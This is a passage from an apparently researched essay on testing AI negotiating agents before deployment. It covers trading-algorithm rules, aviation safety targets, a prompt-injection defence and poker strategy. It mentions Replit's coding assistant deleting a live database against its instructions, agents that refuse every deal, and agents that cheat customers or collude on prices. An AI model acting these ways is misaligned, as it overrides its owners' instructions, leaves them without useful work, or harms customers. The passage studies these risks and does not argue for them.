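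Rules for algorithmic trading come closer to setting a condition for deployment. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them. Each year, they must also run their systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Firms must have controls that block orders outside set limits on price and size. These controls work like the price floor in the bargaining example, although each firm chooses its own limits. The regulation doesn't require firms to train an opponent against the algorithm, so an algorithm could pass the tests and still trade in a way that a competitor could predict and exploit.

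Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, so engineers also have to analyse how each part of an aircraft could fail. The target is a useful precedent for setting a number, but an aircraft component, unlike an AI agent, doesn't fail more often because someone has learned how to profit from its failure.

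Rabanser and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents, in which an agent must reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot to full use. Their measures don't cover losses to an adversary, so an agent that negotiates with strangers would also need a limit on those losses.

### Costs and harms outside the limit

An agent can avoid losses by refusing every deal, so a deployment gate also needs a minimum standard for ordinary work, such as a minimum share of reasonable offers that the agent must accept. Otherwise developers would have an incentive to make agents too cautious to be useful.

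The performance an owner has to give up varies. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which controls an agent's actions with software outside the model, completed 77 percent of tasks in a test with prompt injection, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. In poker, Li and Huang found that against an opponent who called far too often, a cautious strategy kept 46 percent of the available gain and was 6 percent as exploitable as a best response. Against an opponent with only slight weaknesses, a cautious strategy gained almost nothing.

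The decision should also take into account what the agent would replace. If the company's human buyers lose \$60 per deal to the same hostile suppliers, rejecting an agent that loses \$45 would leave the company with the larger loss. The owner could reasonably allow the agent as a replacement while keeping \$40 as the long-term goal. The comparison must account for scale, because a trick that works on one copy of an agent will usually work on every copy, while human buyers may not all fall for it.

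A more serious objection is that people may treat a pass as proof that an agent is safe and stop supervising it, even if the test covered only one adversary with a small budget. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good scores to justify early deployment if they treat those scores as sufficient. The danger is greatest when the only evidence comes from a trained adversary. A better certificate would state the tested version, the attack budget and whether the limit is based on a proof, an enforced floor or a failed search. Operators would still need to monitor the agent and be able to stop it.

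Some harms don't fit into a payoff. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database against its instructions. An agent could also give away personal data while getting an excellent price. If the owner assigned a dollar value to such events, a profitable enough deal could offset them. Separate prohibitions, enforced by software where possible, prevent this kind of offsetting.

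A limit on the owner's loss also doesn't protect anyone else. An agent that cheats its customers may be very hard to exploit. Two sellers' agents could keep prices high and earn good profits for both owners, and neither agent's test would include the customers' losses.
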